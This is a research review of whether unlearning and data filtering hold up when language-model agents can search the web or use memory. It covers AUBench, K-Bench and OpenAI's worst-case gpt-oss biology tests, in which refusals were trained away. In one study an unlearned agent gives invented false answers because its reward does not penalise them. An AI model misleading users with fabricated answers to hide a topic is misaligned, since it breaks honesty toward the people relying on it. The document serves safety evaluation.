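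The published examples suggest that it sometimes did so by giving false answers. One question asks who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*. After the first stage, the agent found the right author, H. P. Lovecraft. After the second stage, it searched a film database, received a list that included another title containing Lovecraft's name, and answered Ramsey Campbell, adding that "external knowledge" confirmed this. On another question, it completed the phrase "King of ___" about Stephen King with the meaningless word "abilia".

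Such answers are unsurprising because the reward table has no penalty for false statements about a forgotten topic. A fluent wrong answer withholds the forgotten information as well as a refusal does, but it misleads the user. ROUGE cannot distinguish the two because both score low.

### Costs and further tests

To check whether any extra refusal training would give the same benefit, the researchers tried two simpler alternatives on the same starting NPO model. Training on fixed refusals lowered the RWKU score with tools from 68.6 to 59.9, and DPO on the best and worst of four runs lowered it to 58.1. Agentic Tool Unlearning lowered it to 47.5, but took 1.97 hours to train, compared with 1.10 for fixed refusals and 1.35 for DPO. It also lowered the score on related facts that the model should have kept from 60.6 to 55.8, while the alternatives left it at 58.8 and 60.5.

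The second stage's effect on nearby knowledge varied. After refusal tuning, it lowered the nearby-knowledge score from 67.8 to 61.7, but after gradient ascent and DPO the score rose by about a point. For Qwen-3-8B, the score rose by five points. An agent that becomes worse at answering questions about a forgotten person's colleagues or works would be less useful for ordinary research, and it is unclear from the results when this will happen.

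General tool use suffered less. On 40 tasks with four kinds of tool absent from the training, such as airline booking and spreadsheets, the original model succeeded 80.0% of the time, the NPO model 92.5%, and the model after both stages 87.5%. The drop from the first stage to the second is two tasks. These tasks show that the model can still operate tools, but they have little to do with searching for information on a topic close to a forgotten one.

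Chen and colleagues also replaced several of the search tools with similar ones that the model had not used in training. The final score was 46.7, almost the same as with the original tools, so the training does not seem to depend on particular tool names or result formats.

They then tested prompts that pressed the agents to retrieve information or repeat what they had found, which made them use tools on every question about a forgotten topic. Adding the second stage kept scores lower than the first stage alone under every prompt, but the worst prompt still raised the final model's score from 47.5 to 59.6. Lin and colleagues define recoverability by the worst case, so the score under ordinary prompts understates it. The threat model allows a deployer to control the prompt, so the deployer can choose the one that is worst for the developer.

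It is also uncertain how well the training extends to new questions. The researchers checked this for one person, Stephen King, by training on 28 questions and testing on 19 others. The score fell from 52.6 to 36.8. This improvement came entirely from direct and adversarial questions, and the fill-in-the-blank score stayed at 33.3. The researchers treat the result as preliminary evidence because the test is small.

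The choice of judge strongly affected the final score. In a check against human ratings of 72 runs, Qwen-2.5-7B, the judge used in the main experiments, gave exactly the same reward as the humans 63.9% of the time and matched its sign (positive, negative or zero) 83.3% of the time. Two other Qwen judges agreed with the humans less often, and training with them left final scores of 53.1 and 60.0, compared with 47.5 for the main judge. The worse of these two judges was a newer and slightly larger model, so a developer could not simply choose the largest judge available.

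### No search test on hazardous knowledge

Famous people and Harry Potter are convenient subjects because a search engine can easily find the answers. Hazardous knowledge may be harder to find and use. The equivalent experiment would give a search tool to a model that has unlearned the WMDP material, but no published study appears to have done this.

The survey by Xu and colleagues covers research up to late August 2026 and identifies three studies as direct evidence about unlearning in agents. None of them involves WMDP, and they differ from one another in what they try to remove:

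- ToolDelete removes a model's skill at using particular tools. After it removed a fifth of the tools from one model, performance with them fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance with the remaining tools barely changed.
- Wang and colleagues removed medical information from a model's weights and its stored memory together. In one test, searches of the memory no longer returned any of the deleted items, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly.
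- An audit of agent memory inserted made-up secrets into conversation histories and then deleted them. Deleting only the original records left some of the secrets in summaries that the agent had written, and a full purge removed them.

These three do not include Chen and colleagues' study, so the survey may have missed others. Still, with so few direct studies of agents, it is quite possible that no one has run this experiment.

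The closest substitute is the open-book biology test by O'Brien and colleagues, but it did not require models to search, and it tested data filtering, with or without circuit breaking, rather than unlearning alone. The benchmark from Lin and colleagues includes a search tool, but it asks about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, and search lowered scores on both forgotten and retained material.

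The results for famous people are a poor basis for predicting results on WMDP. Chen and colleagues did not test RMU, the method most closely associated with that benchmark. Qwen models treated with NPO could read a search result about a forgotten person and repeat the answer, but the RMU-treated Gemma model that Peng and colleagues tested could not repeat even a sentence from its prompt. An RMU-treated agent might therefore find the right virology paper and then produce nonsense, or its output might break down before it could write a valid search query. Prediction is also harder because Li and colleagues made WMDP multiple-choice, so the agent can put the answer options into its searches, which someone with an open question could not do.

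## When tool access lowers the score

In tests by Lin and colleagues, search lowered the scores of six unlearned models. Scores fell by about as much on the material the models were meant to keep as on the material they had unlearned. Chen and colleagues tested other unlearned models on famous people and Harry Potter, and search tools raised the scores of all of them.

### An agent with three sources

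Lin and colleagues built their benchmark, AUBench, from TOFU's 200 invented authors. An agent in AUBench has up to three sources of information:

- **Weights.** The model trained on all 4,000 TOFU questions and answers, and then unlearned ten of the authors.
- **Memory.** A program called Mem0 extracts short records from text and stores them. For each question, it adds the most relevant records to the prompt.
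- **Search.** The model can search 800 fixed offline web pages.

The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each unlearned with gradient difference, KL minimization and NPO. They answered 200 questions about the ten forgotten authors and 3,800 about the retained authors. The scores below are token F1 out of 100, with the score for the forgotten authors first.

| Model and method | Closed-book | With memory | With search | With both |
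|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no unlearning | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL minimization | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, no unlearning | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
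| Qwen, KL minimization | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |
| Average of the six unlearned models | 29.7 / 34.9 | 33.7 / 56.8 | 12.9 / 17.3 | 20.6 / 39.8 |

Search lowered the average score by 16.8 points on forgotten authors and 17.6 on retained ones. Memory raised the forgotten-author score in five of the six cases and the retained-author score in all six.

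### Failing to operate the tool

Lin and colleagues also recorded how often each model called the search tool and how often the model gave an empty answer, which scores zero. The table gives these rates for the forgotten authors. The last column gives the estimated average score of the non-empty answers, calculated by dividing the score with search by the share of answers that were not empty.

| Model and method | Called search | Empty answers | F1 closed-book | F1 with search | F1, non-empty answers |
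|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 96.0% | 0.0% | 43.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama, KL minimization | 96.0% | 0.0% | 47.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama, NPO | 41.5% | 0.0% | 27.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 78.0% | 58.0% | 20.9 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, KL minimization | 60.5% | 24.5% | 16.8 | 14.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen, NPO | 73.5% | 29.0% | 21.9 | 10.7 | 15.1 |

Empty answers accounted for all of Qwen's drop in score with KL minimization and part of its drop with the other two methods. They were almost as common for retained authors (24% to 53%), so the problem was not specific to forgotten authors.

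Llama's answers were worse in this test, even though none were empty and two of its three versions searched almost every time. Some of the loss could come from wording, because training on TOFU teaches a model to write sentences like the reference answers. An agent that reports a search result in other words loses points even when it is right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that token F1 can miss equivalent answers, and they report no scores from a model judge.

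The results with both memory and search are the best evidence that forgetting did not cause the drop. After gradient difference, Llama with memory alone scored 69.7 on retained authors, whom it had not been trained to forget. Adding the search tool lowered the score to 26.1, even though the prompt still included the memory records.

Qwen recovered much better with both search and memory than with search alone, and Lin and colleagues infer that its poor results with search alone were probably not due to general damage. But on retained authors, its three versions called the search tool on 58% to 81% of questions when they had search alone, and on 22% or fewer when they also had memory. Because Qwen rarely searched when it had memory, its better results are only weak evidence that it can search well.

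The benchmark's most striking result came from Qwen after KL minimization, which had the lowest closed-book score on forgotten authors of all six models (16.8) but the highest in the complete agent (36.9). A developer who chose a method by its closed-book score would therefore have chosen the one that did worst in the complete system. Search can't explain this reversal, because the agent searched on only one of the 200 questions. Adding memory alone had already raised the score to 30.1. The rest of the increase probably came from the different prompt, which also described a tool that the agent hardly used.

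### No comparison model with tools

Lin and colleagues tested the original models only closed-book, so we can't calculate the surviving gap or know whether search would have halved those models' scores too. The researchers also describe a reference agent that would know only the retained authors, but report no scores for it.

Llama after KL minimization is a rough substitute for the missing comparison model, because unlearning hardly changed its closed-book scores, which were 1.9 points below the original's on forgotten authors and 0.2 above on retained ones. Search still cut its retained-author score from 50.4 to 24.8. The original Llama would probably have done badly with search too, but this isn't certain, because RMU's results on TOFU showed that closed-book scores can hide serious damage to a model's ability to use text.

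K-Bench gives another reason to suspect the training that came before unlearning. Yu and colleagues trained a small add-on for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions and answers about invented people. They then asked the model about other invented people, whose details were in its prompt or in a searchable store. Although the model had not gone through unlearning, on 92.8% of the questions it skipped the reasoning and tool calls that the agent program required and wrote only an answer.

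Without the add-on, the same model could use the stores. The requested detail appeared somewhere in the run for 60% of questions when it was in searchable text, and for 86% when it was in a database. TOFU training also consists of short questions and answers about invented people, so it could have damaged the AUBench agents in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect, though, because two of the Llama agents in AUBench could still call the tool.

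Unlearning can do further damage. When Yu and colleagues applied gradient difference to a Llama model that had memorized personal details, 94% of its agent runs failed and it revealed almost nothing. But the model could still pick the right detail from four options 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Measuring only what the agent revealed would have made the forgetting look excellent.

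A more specific failure appeared when a model's activations were edited while it was running. The agent planned the right lookup but then searched for the template's placeholder for a full name instead of the person's actual name. It got no results and repeated itself until it reached the step limit. This happened in 97% of the failed runs attributed to this kind of editing.

### Did the stores contain the forgotten authors?

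Lin and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what the agents could look up. They describe the benchmark's offline web as having records for 200 authors and 4,000 facts, which is all of TOFU, and they interpret the memory results as evidence that memory restored access to forgotten facts. But in the caption of their overview diagram, they write that the memory and web pages "contain no record of the forget entity". They call both stores "released", but the paper has no link to them or to the code.

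Memory raised the average score by 21.9 points on retained authors but by only 4.0 on forgotten ones. If the stores covered all 200 authors, AUBench tests recovery as intended, and the gap would suggest that unlearning made the models worse at using text about the forgotten authors, as Peng and colleagues found with several methods.

If the forgotten authors were missing from the agents' sources, the agents had no information about them to recover. Their scores on those authors would then show only how a model answers when it receives records about other people, and AUBench would provide no evidence about whether search or memory can undo unlearning. The tests on retained authors would still show how well the agents use their sources in general.

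The scores fit the second account better, at least for memory. Unlearning by KL minimization left Llama almost unchanged, so it should have been able to read about all the authors equally well. Memory raised its score on retained authors by 20.8 points but lowered its score on forgotten authors by 2.0. Damage to reading is unlikely to have caused such a large difference in a model that had changed so little, and missing records would explain it much more easily.

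The other models show a similar pattern. With memory, five of the six unlearned models beat the original model's closed-book score on retained authors, but none beat its closed-book score on forgotten authors with any combination of sources.

In one published example, however, the answer improved with memory. The question was how Raven Marais's early life had shaped their writing, and the reference answer mentions a lawyer father and a zoologist mother. After NPO, Qwen left out both parents' jobs in its closed-book answer. With memory, it included the zoologist mother, which is hard to guess.

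This fact may have come from the memory, but it could also have come from the weights. Qwen scored 46.1 on questions about the forgotten authors' parents and families before unlearning, and it still scored 31.0 after NPO, the highest of the nine question types. A longer prompt might have brought out any remaining knowledge. Similarly, in one of the runs by Chen and colleagues, the model correctly answered a question about Stephen King's birthplace after an unsuccessful search.

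With search, the same model answered the question about Raven Marais by describing Simon Makoni's childhood in Harare. This could have happened because Marais had no page and the search returned the closest one available, or because the query was badly written.

The five increases on forgotten authors are therefore weak evidence that memory restored removed facts. If the store didn't contain those facts, the increases could come from leftover knowledge or from words that the forgotten authors' answers share with other records. Reading the records that Mem0 retrieved for the 200 questions would probably show whether memory restored the facts.

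### Stored memory as a recovery route

Unlearning changes only a model's weights, so it can't remove facts from an agent's separate memory store. In K-Bench, closed-book tests modelled on TOFU and MUSE found no sign of personal details that were only in an agent's prompt or searchable stores. The Llama agent still revealed those details in 22% to 86% of its runs, depending on where the details were kept.

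Deleting the stored copy is hard. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* tests six memory systems and a model with the whole conversation in its prompt. They retained information reliably but mostly failed to forget it on request, and almost no request passed every check. The conversations were synthetic, and the test did not include tools, logs or outside services, which may hold more copies.

Wang and colleagues tried to remove information from a model's weights and memory together. Their method first blocks retrieval of the stored record, then follows links to any summaries or other notes made from it. It deletes notes that depend only on that record and keeps those with other sources. It then trains the model to respond to questions about the deleted material more like a model with random weights. Clearing the memory first prevents this training from using retrieved copies of the material.

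They tested the method on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The share that the memory could answer fell from 78% to 14%, while for retained questions it rose slightly, from 54% to 56%. The following table gives the accuracy of the complete agent, which can also use its weights:

| What the method changed | Forgotten questions | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% |
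| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% |

Clearing the memory removed most of the stored information but had little effect on the agent's answers, probably because the questions concern general medicine, which the model already knew well. The original agent did about as well on questions it had never seen, so an agent that had never seen the forgotten questions would probably also get around 90% of them right. A score of 73% therefore looks more like suppression than the result of never having seen them. Private facts about an invented patient would have been a better test, because the model could not have worked them out from its medical training. The agent also had no web search, so the experiment does not show whether it could have found the deleted material elsewhere.

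### Why the two studies disagree

Chen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both tested Qwen3-8B with NPO, so the choice of model and method can't explain the difference between their results. Much else was different:

| | Chen and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten subjects | Famous people | Invented authors |
| How the model learned about them | Its original training | Further training on questions and answers |
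| What the agent could search | The web, Wikipedia and a database of famous people | 800 offline pages, which may have left out the forgotten authors |
| Measure | ROUGE-L recall | Token F1 |
| Score on forgotten subjects, without and with search | 28.3 → 86.0 | 21.9 → 10.7 |

Pages missing from the store could explain why search failed to help with the forgotten authors, but not why scores on the retained authors also halved, since both accounts of the stores imply that the agents could look those authors up.

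Damaged tool use is a better explanation for that general decline. It directly explains Qwen's empty answers, and the K-Bench results show that question-and-answer training can break an agent even without unlearning. The models that Chen and colleagues tested on famous people did not need this training because they already knew about those people. Their unlearning was also gentler, since it trained only small add-on matrices in the attention layers, whereas the settings that Lin and colleagues give for gradient difference and KL minimization change all the weights by default.

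This explanation has to be broader for Llama, which usually called the tool and always wrote something. It may have written poor queries, received the wrong pages or failed to turn the results into an answer. Gu and colleagues found in tests with nanochat that irrelevant passages can lower a model's score even when the right one is present. The search logs and retrieved pages would show which step went wrong in Llama's runs.

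A loss of reading ability could explain some of the results on forgotten authors, especially after gradient difference, which Peng and colleagues found particularly damaging on Gemma. This explanation is less convincing for NPO, because their Qwen3-8B could usually still use a supplied fact after NPO. It can't explain the results on retained authors, because all six models could use memory records about them.

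Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning may instead have left Llama's weights with an altered version of the facts, which then conflicted with the search results. This is hard to reconcile with their own scores. Memory records should have caused the same conflict, but they raised Llama's scores on retained authors by 12.5 to 21.0 points. KL minimization also left Llama's knowledge of those authors almost unchanged, so there should have been little conflict.

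The choice of measure may have widened the difference between the studies. In one run by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to name a Stephen King collection and replied with a full sentence ending in the right title, *Different Seasons*. ROUGE-L recall gave this full marks because it ignores extra words. Token F1 would give it 0.22, since two of its 16 tokens are in the reference. Scoring both sets of answers with the same model judge would remove this difference in scoring, but the empty answers would still count as failures.

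Damaged tool use is therefore the most likely main cause of the drop in AUBench, and missing pages may explain why search didn't offset any of the drop on the forgotten authors. Neither cause would protect a developer for long, because someone else could repair the tool use with further training or put the right page directly in the prompt.

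## A data-filtered open-weight model with web browsing on biology tasks

The gpt-oss-120b model is a more realistic test case for hazardous knowledge than famous people and invented authors, which are a weak guide to it. OpenAI released this text-only model, which has about 117 billion parameters, for anyone to download in August 2025. The company had filtered the training data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Before the release, it also tested how much the model could help with biological weapons, and let it browse the web in many of the tests.

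### Why OpenAI ran the tests

A company that releases a model's weights can't take them back. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refuse harmful requests, although other people can train those refusals away. The researchers instead tried to estimate the worst case, assuming a skilled attacker who can spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

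They wanted to know how capable such an attacker could make gpt-oss, and how much that would add to what other open models already offered. OpenAI's safety policy defines a threshold called "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

OpenAI had limited the model's biology training in two ways. It reused filters built for GPT-4o, an earlier model, to remove harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also roughly halved the data it used from several biology-related datasets. The paper does not report how much text the filters removed or how much harmful material they missed.

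To imitate the attacker, the researchers trained the model further to stop refusing, to browse more effectively and to answer biology questions.

### The tests and the other models

OpenAI's own tests cover four kinds of question:

- **Tacit Knowledge** has multiple-choice questions about things that specialists usually learn from colleagues or from practice.
- **Free Response** asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, which a language model grades against an expert's marking scheme.
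- **ProtocolQA** describes a published laboratory procedure with a mistake in it and the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure.
- **TroubleshootingBench** also asks about mistakes in procedures, but scientists wrote these procedures from their own work and they are not available online.

Most of these questions are harmless stand-ins, and only Free Response led to many refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests.

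The researchers compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which had no browser and no extra training. To represent an open model with search, they used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to run on DeepSeek R1. They also included a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that could browse and did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold.

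### Scores with and without browsing

Wallace and colleagues report these scores on OpenAI's own tests, in percent:

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench | Free Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, before further training | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, with browsing | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 66.9 |
| The same, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 | 71.5 |
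| Qwen 3 Thinking, no browsing | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K2, no browsing | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, no browsing | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 | 74.4 |

The released model scored zero on Free Response entirely because of refusals. After the researchers removed the refusals, it scored 62.5% without a browser, well above their rough estimate of 20% for human experts. A tester who looked only at the released model could have wrongly attributed the zero to the data filter instead of the refusal training.

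Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to isolating the browser's effect. The browser helped most on Tacit Knowledge (8.4 points), where finding an answer may mean tracking down the author of a paper, and least on TroubleshootingBench (0.9 points), whose procedures are not on the web. That pattern makes sense, but the smaller differences may be due to chance. The ProtocolQA score fell by four points when refusals were removed, which is more than the browser later added, even though removing refusals should not have changed the model's knowledge of harmless procedures.

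The next table gives scores on three of the four SecureBio tests. These three tests cover laboratory work with human pathogens, general molecular biology, and "world-class" biology questions that only a few specialists can answer.

| Model | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-class biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| The same, with browsing | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
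| The same, with browsing and biology training | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, no browsing | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

Browsing again helped gpt-oss much more on some subjects than on others. The world-class test had only 70 questions, so the 7.6-point gain there is about five questions. The additional biology training made little difference on any of the three.

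Browsing helped much less in a parallel cybersecurity experiment, in which Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to solve hacking challenges. The model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, which browsing would not fix.

### Below o3, and close to other open models

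After all its training, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and half a point lower on Free Response. On tests about laboratory mistakes, o3 led by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. The two models performed similarly on average across the SecureBio tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss stayed below o3 overall, and therefore below High.

Both models also scored below humans on procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a median of 42% for the 19 scientists who took ProtocolQA, compared with 28.2% for the trained gpt-oss and 39.2% for o3. On TroubleshootingBench, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Taking the most common answer from many gpt-oss attempts did not help.

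After its training, gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models compared, but not by much, except on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing it might add a little biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do. The comparison favours gpt-oss, since the three open models in the first table had neither a browser nor extra training. With both, they might have matched or beaten it, which strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little. The study therefore also underestimates how dangerous the other models could become. The researchers warn that a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level of capability even if each adds only a little.

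The finding about the High threshold is harder for outsiders to check. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them.

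### Keeping the answers out of the browser

A model with live browsing can look up the answers when test questions come from public sources. OpenAI kept a list of blocked websites for ProtocolQA and for a separate virology test, and removed search results from those sites. The sites blocked for ProtocolQA included a public collection of laboratory procedures. A classifier then checked the browsing records for signs of cheating, and people reviewed every record it flagged.

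The other defence was to use questions with no answers online. OpenAI's partners had never published the Tacit Knowledge set, and the scientists behind TroubleshootingBench had to change several steps of any procedure they adapted from a publication.

However, a real user whose experiment had failed could open the blocked collection of procedures, and would be right to do so. The small gain on ProtocolQA may therefore understate how much the web would help with this kind of problem. Unblocking the site for that reason alone would be a mistake, because the model could then find the original procedure and compare it with the altered one, which takes much less understanding than diagnosing the error.

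### What the study can say about filtering

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with live browsing but did not train an unfiltered version for comparison. The tables therefore contain only two of the four scores needed to measure how much of the filter's effect remains when the model can browse. O'Brien and colleagues had a proper comparison model, but they supplied the answer in a passage instead of using live browsing.

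DeepSeek's scores are a reason not to read gpt-oss's gains from browsing as restored knowledge. If Perplexity's product is DeepSeek R1 with search, then with browsing R1 scored 6.5 points higher on human pathogens, 1.3 on molecular biology and 16.4 on world-class biology. Each gain was larger than gpt-oss's on the same test, and the tests ranked in the same order by size of gain for both models. The size of the gain seems to depend a great deal on the questions and on how much the model already knows about them. Perplexity may also have trained the model further or added other software, so these gains don't isolate the effect of browsing either.

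It is also somewhat unclear what changed between the rows for gpt-oss. The model could already use a browser before OpenAI trained it further, and the paper does not specify whether the version labelled "with browsing" was only given the tool or was also trained further to use it. The final version combined browsing with training in both browsing and biology. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, which fits the tables, but they did not test the fully trained model without the browser.

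The researchers made one rough comparison to test the effect of filtering the training data. OpenAI's o4-mini matched gpt-oss on general tests, but its biology data had not been cut in the same way, so they expected it to do better on biology. After they trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data they had used for gpt-oss, the two models performed about equally. In their view, limiting the biology data had not been an easy way to reduce the model's biology ability.

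This is weak evidence about the filter. The stated difference between the models is the halving of biology datasets, and o4-mini's training data may also have been filtered for weapons-related material, since OpenAI had already built those filters for GPT-4o. Halving a dataset also doesn't remove a subject, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. If both models had a browser in this comparison, as they did on the Free Response questions in OpenAI's model card, the browser could have hidden a difference in what they had learned in training.

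Even a clear lead for o4-mini would have been hard to interpret. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 23.4% correctly without browsing and gpt-oss answered 16.8%. OpenAI attributes this difference to gpt-oss being a smaller model with less knowledge of the world, which could also have explained a gap in biology.

Even without an unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison, we can conclude that the filter did not leave the model ignorant of biology, or even of the subjects in the Free Response questions. It scored 62.5% on those questions without a browser and before the additional biology training. By contrast, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored near chance on closed-book tests, though those models were much smaller and the tests were different. When a filter leaves as much knowledge in the weights as gpt-oss has, browsing has less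 to restore.

The missing documents might still matter for harder tasks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that adding them back and continuing the original training might raise the model's capability further. They did not try this, but their result with o4-mini led them to suspect that it would not bring a quick improvement.

### Later models and later tests

The scores from 2025 are already a poor guide to open models' biology knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports tests of 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on several of SecureBio's tests. Kimi K3 scored 59.3% on molecular biology without tools. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss had reached only 48.8% with a browser and extra training. The versions of the test may differ slightly, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten points.

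It is less clear how much better the newer models are at searching. Reflection AI ran its biology knowledge tests without tools, so those tests measure the models' knowledge and reasoning. Only one of its biology tasks, on screening DNA orders, gave the models live web search. Kimi K3 did best on that task with an average of 46.2%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 27.9%. These scores can't be treated as a ranking of search ability, because most models relied mainly on the software in their test environment and there was no run without search for comparison.

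There are still good reasons to expect a wide difference. Beam can take in a million tokens at once, against about 131,000 for gpt-oss, and its training included web search. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, tools raised the score of gpt-oss-120b only from 14.9% to 19.0%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b went from 10.9% to 17.3%, so tools narrowed the gap between the two models from 4.0 points to 1.7. OpenAI had trained both models to run code as well as browse, so search may not account for all of the improvement. But the narrower gap is consistent with a model looking up some of what it lacks, and a model that searches better should be able to look up more.

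None of this supplies the missing comparison. The data filtering Reflection AI describes for Beam covers adult content and personal data, not biology, and the company did not train a second version for comparison. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a newer OpenAI model both as intended for release and with its refusals removed. Comparing those versions can show whether the model is unwilling or unable to do a task, but not what effect a data filter had.

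Other researchers have continued to train filtered models in matched sets. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes removing viral proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. These models work on protein sequences rather than ordinary text, so giving them a web browser would make little sense. The paper instead reports how much further training on the removed proteins is needed to restore the lost ability.

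## Designing an open-book test

None of the studies described so far combines a matched comparison model, a search tool and questions about hazardous biology. A tester who wants all three should first decide where the outside text will come from, because this determines which failures the test can detect.

### Where the text comes from

| Source of text | What the model has to do | What the test misses |
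|---|---|---|
| The correct passage, in the prompt | Read the passage and answer | Searching for text and choosing between passages |
| The correct passage among distractors | Also pick out the right passage | Searching |
| A fixed document collection with a search tool | Also decide to search and write queries that work | The size and variety of the web |
| The live web | Also cope with whatever pages are online that day | Nothing a real user would face, but the tester no longer controls what the model finds |

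Running the conditions in this order adds one difficulty at a time. Suppose a treated model answers 85% of the questions correctly with the passage, 80% with distractors and 45% when it has to search a fixed collection. It can understand text about the subject, so most of its difficulty is with searching. If the comparison model scores 75% on the same collection, removal has probably made the treated model worse at searching. If the comparison model also drops to 45%, the search engine or the collection is more likely the cause.

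Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, show how much the source of text can matter, using ordinary models that had undergone no removal. They took 830 questions from BrowseComp, a set written to be hard to answer even with a web browser, and built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents that includes the evidence for each one. Some models searched the collection with a keyword engine and with a newer engine that compares meanings. Two models also answered with all the evidence already in the prompt. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

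| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |

With the better search engine, GPT-4.1 scored 25 points higher than Qwen3-32B, but it scored only 10 points higher when both were given the evidence. Qwen could use the documents fairly well but seldom searched for them. It averaged 0.94 searches per question, against 8.67 for GPT-4.1, although the prompt told both models to use the tool. A tester who ran only the search conditions could have wrongly attributed Qwen's lower score to ignorance of the subject.

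The choice of search engine also made a large difference. Almost any removal method will look effective if the engine rarely finds the right document, so a test of what a capable attacker could recover needs a good search engine.

A fixed collection also lets evaluators trace individual failures. In BrowseComp-Plus, human annotators marked the documents that hold the evidence for each question. Evaluators can therefore use the logs to check whether a model searched, whether the search returned those documents, and whether the model answered correctly after seeing them. This is more reliable than comparing average scores between conditions, because the prompt also changes.

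The tester should check how much of each document the model receives. Chen and colleagues returned five results per search and showed only the first 512 tokens of each. For 13.5% of the questions, this truncation removed the answer from every document that contained it. Giving GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. Even the short extracts would be too long for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, because five extracts total 2,560 tokens.

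### Building a fixed collection

A fixed collection gives every model the same pages and lets other researchers repeat the test later. Building one takes a lot of work because it has to contain the answers without making them too easy to find. BrowseComp-Plus gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it for web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages supported the whole answer and looking for other pages when they did not. Of the 1,005 questions that reached this stage, 830 passed.

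To find distractors, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, then collected pages that Google returned for the simpler questions. The finished collection has about six evidence documents and 76 distractors per question.

A published list of the documents that answer each question would also have shown whether the AUBench collection from Lin and colleagues covered the forgotten authors.

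A hundred thousand documents is still tiny compared with the web. When Chen and colleagues expanded their collection to 9.8 million, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better engine and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. They concluded that the smaller collection was adequate for comparing systems, but they ran this check only on two weak search agents, and a strong one might respond differently.

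*CORE* (2026) describes tests on two larger collections. One is a Wikipedia snapshot from November 2023, with 232 questions, and the other is a web collection of about 553 million documents. For the web collection, the question writers kept a BrowseComp-Plus question only if the collection supported every step of the reasoning. Wikipedia probably leaves out too much specialist biology for a test of hazardous knowledge. The web collection is closer to what a real agent would face, but new questions would need the same check.

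### Answer keys on the live web

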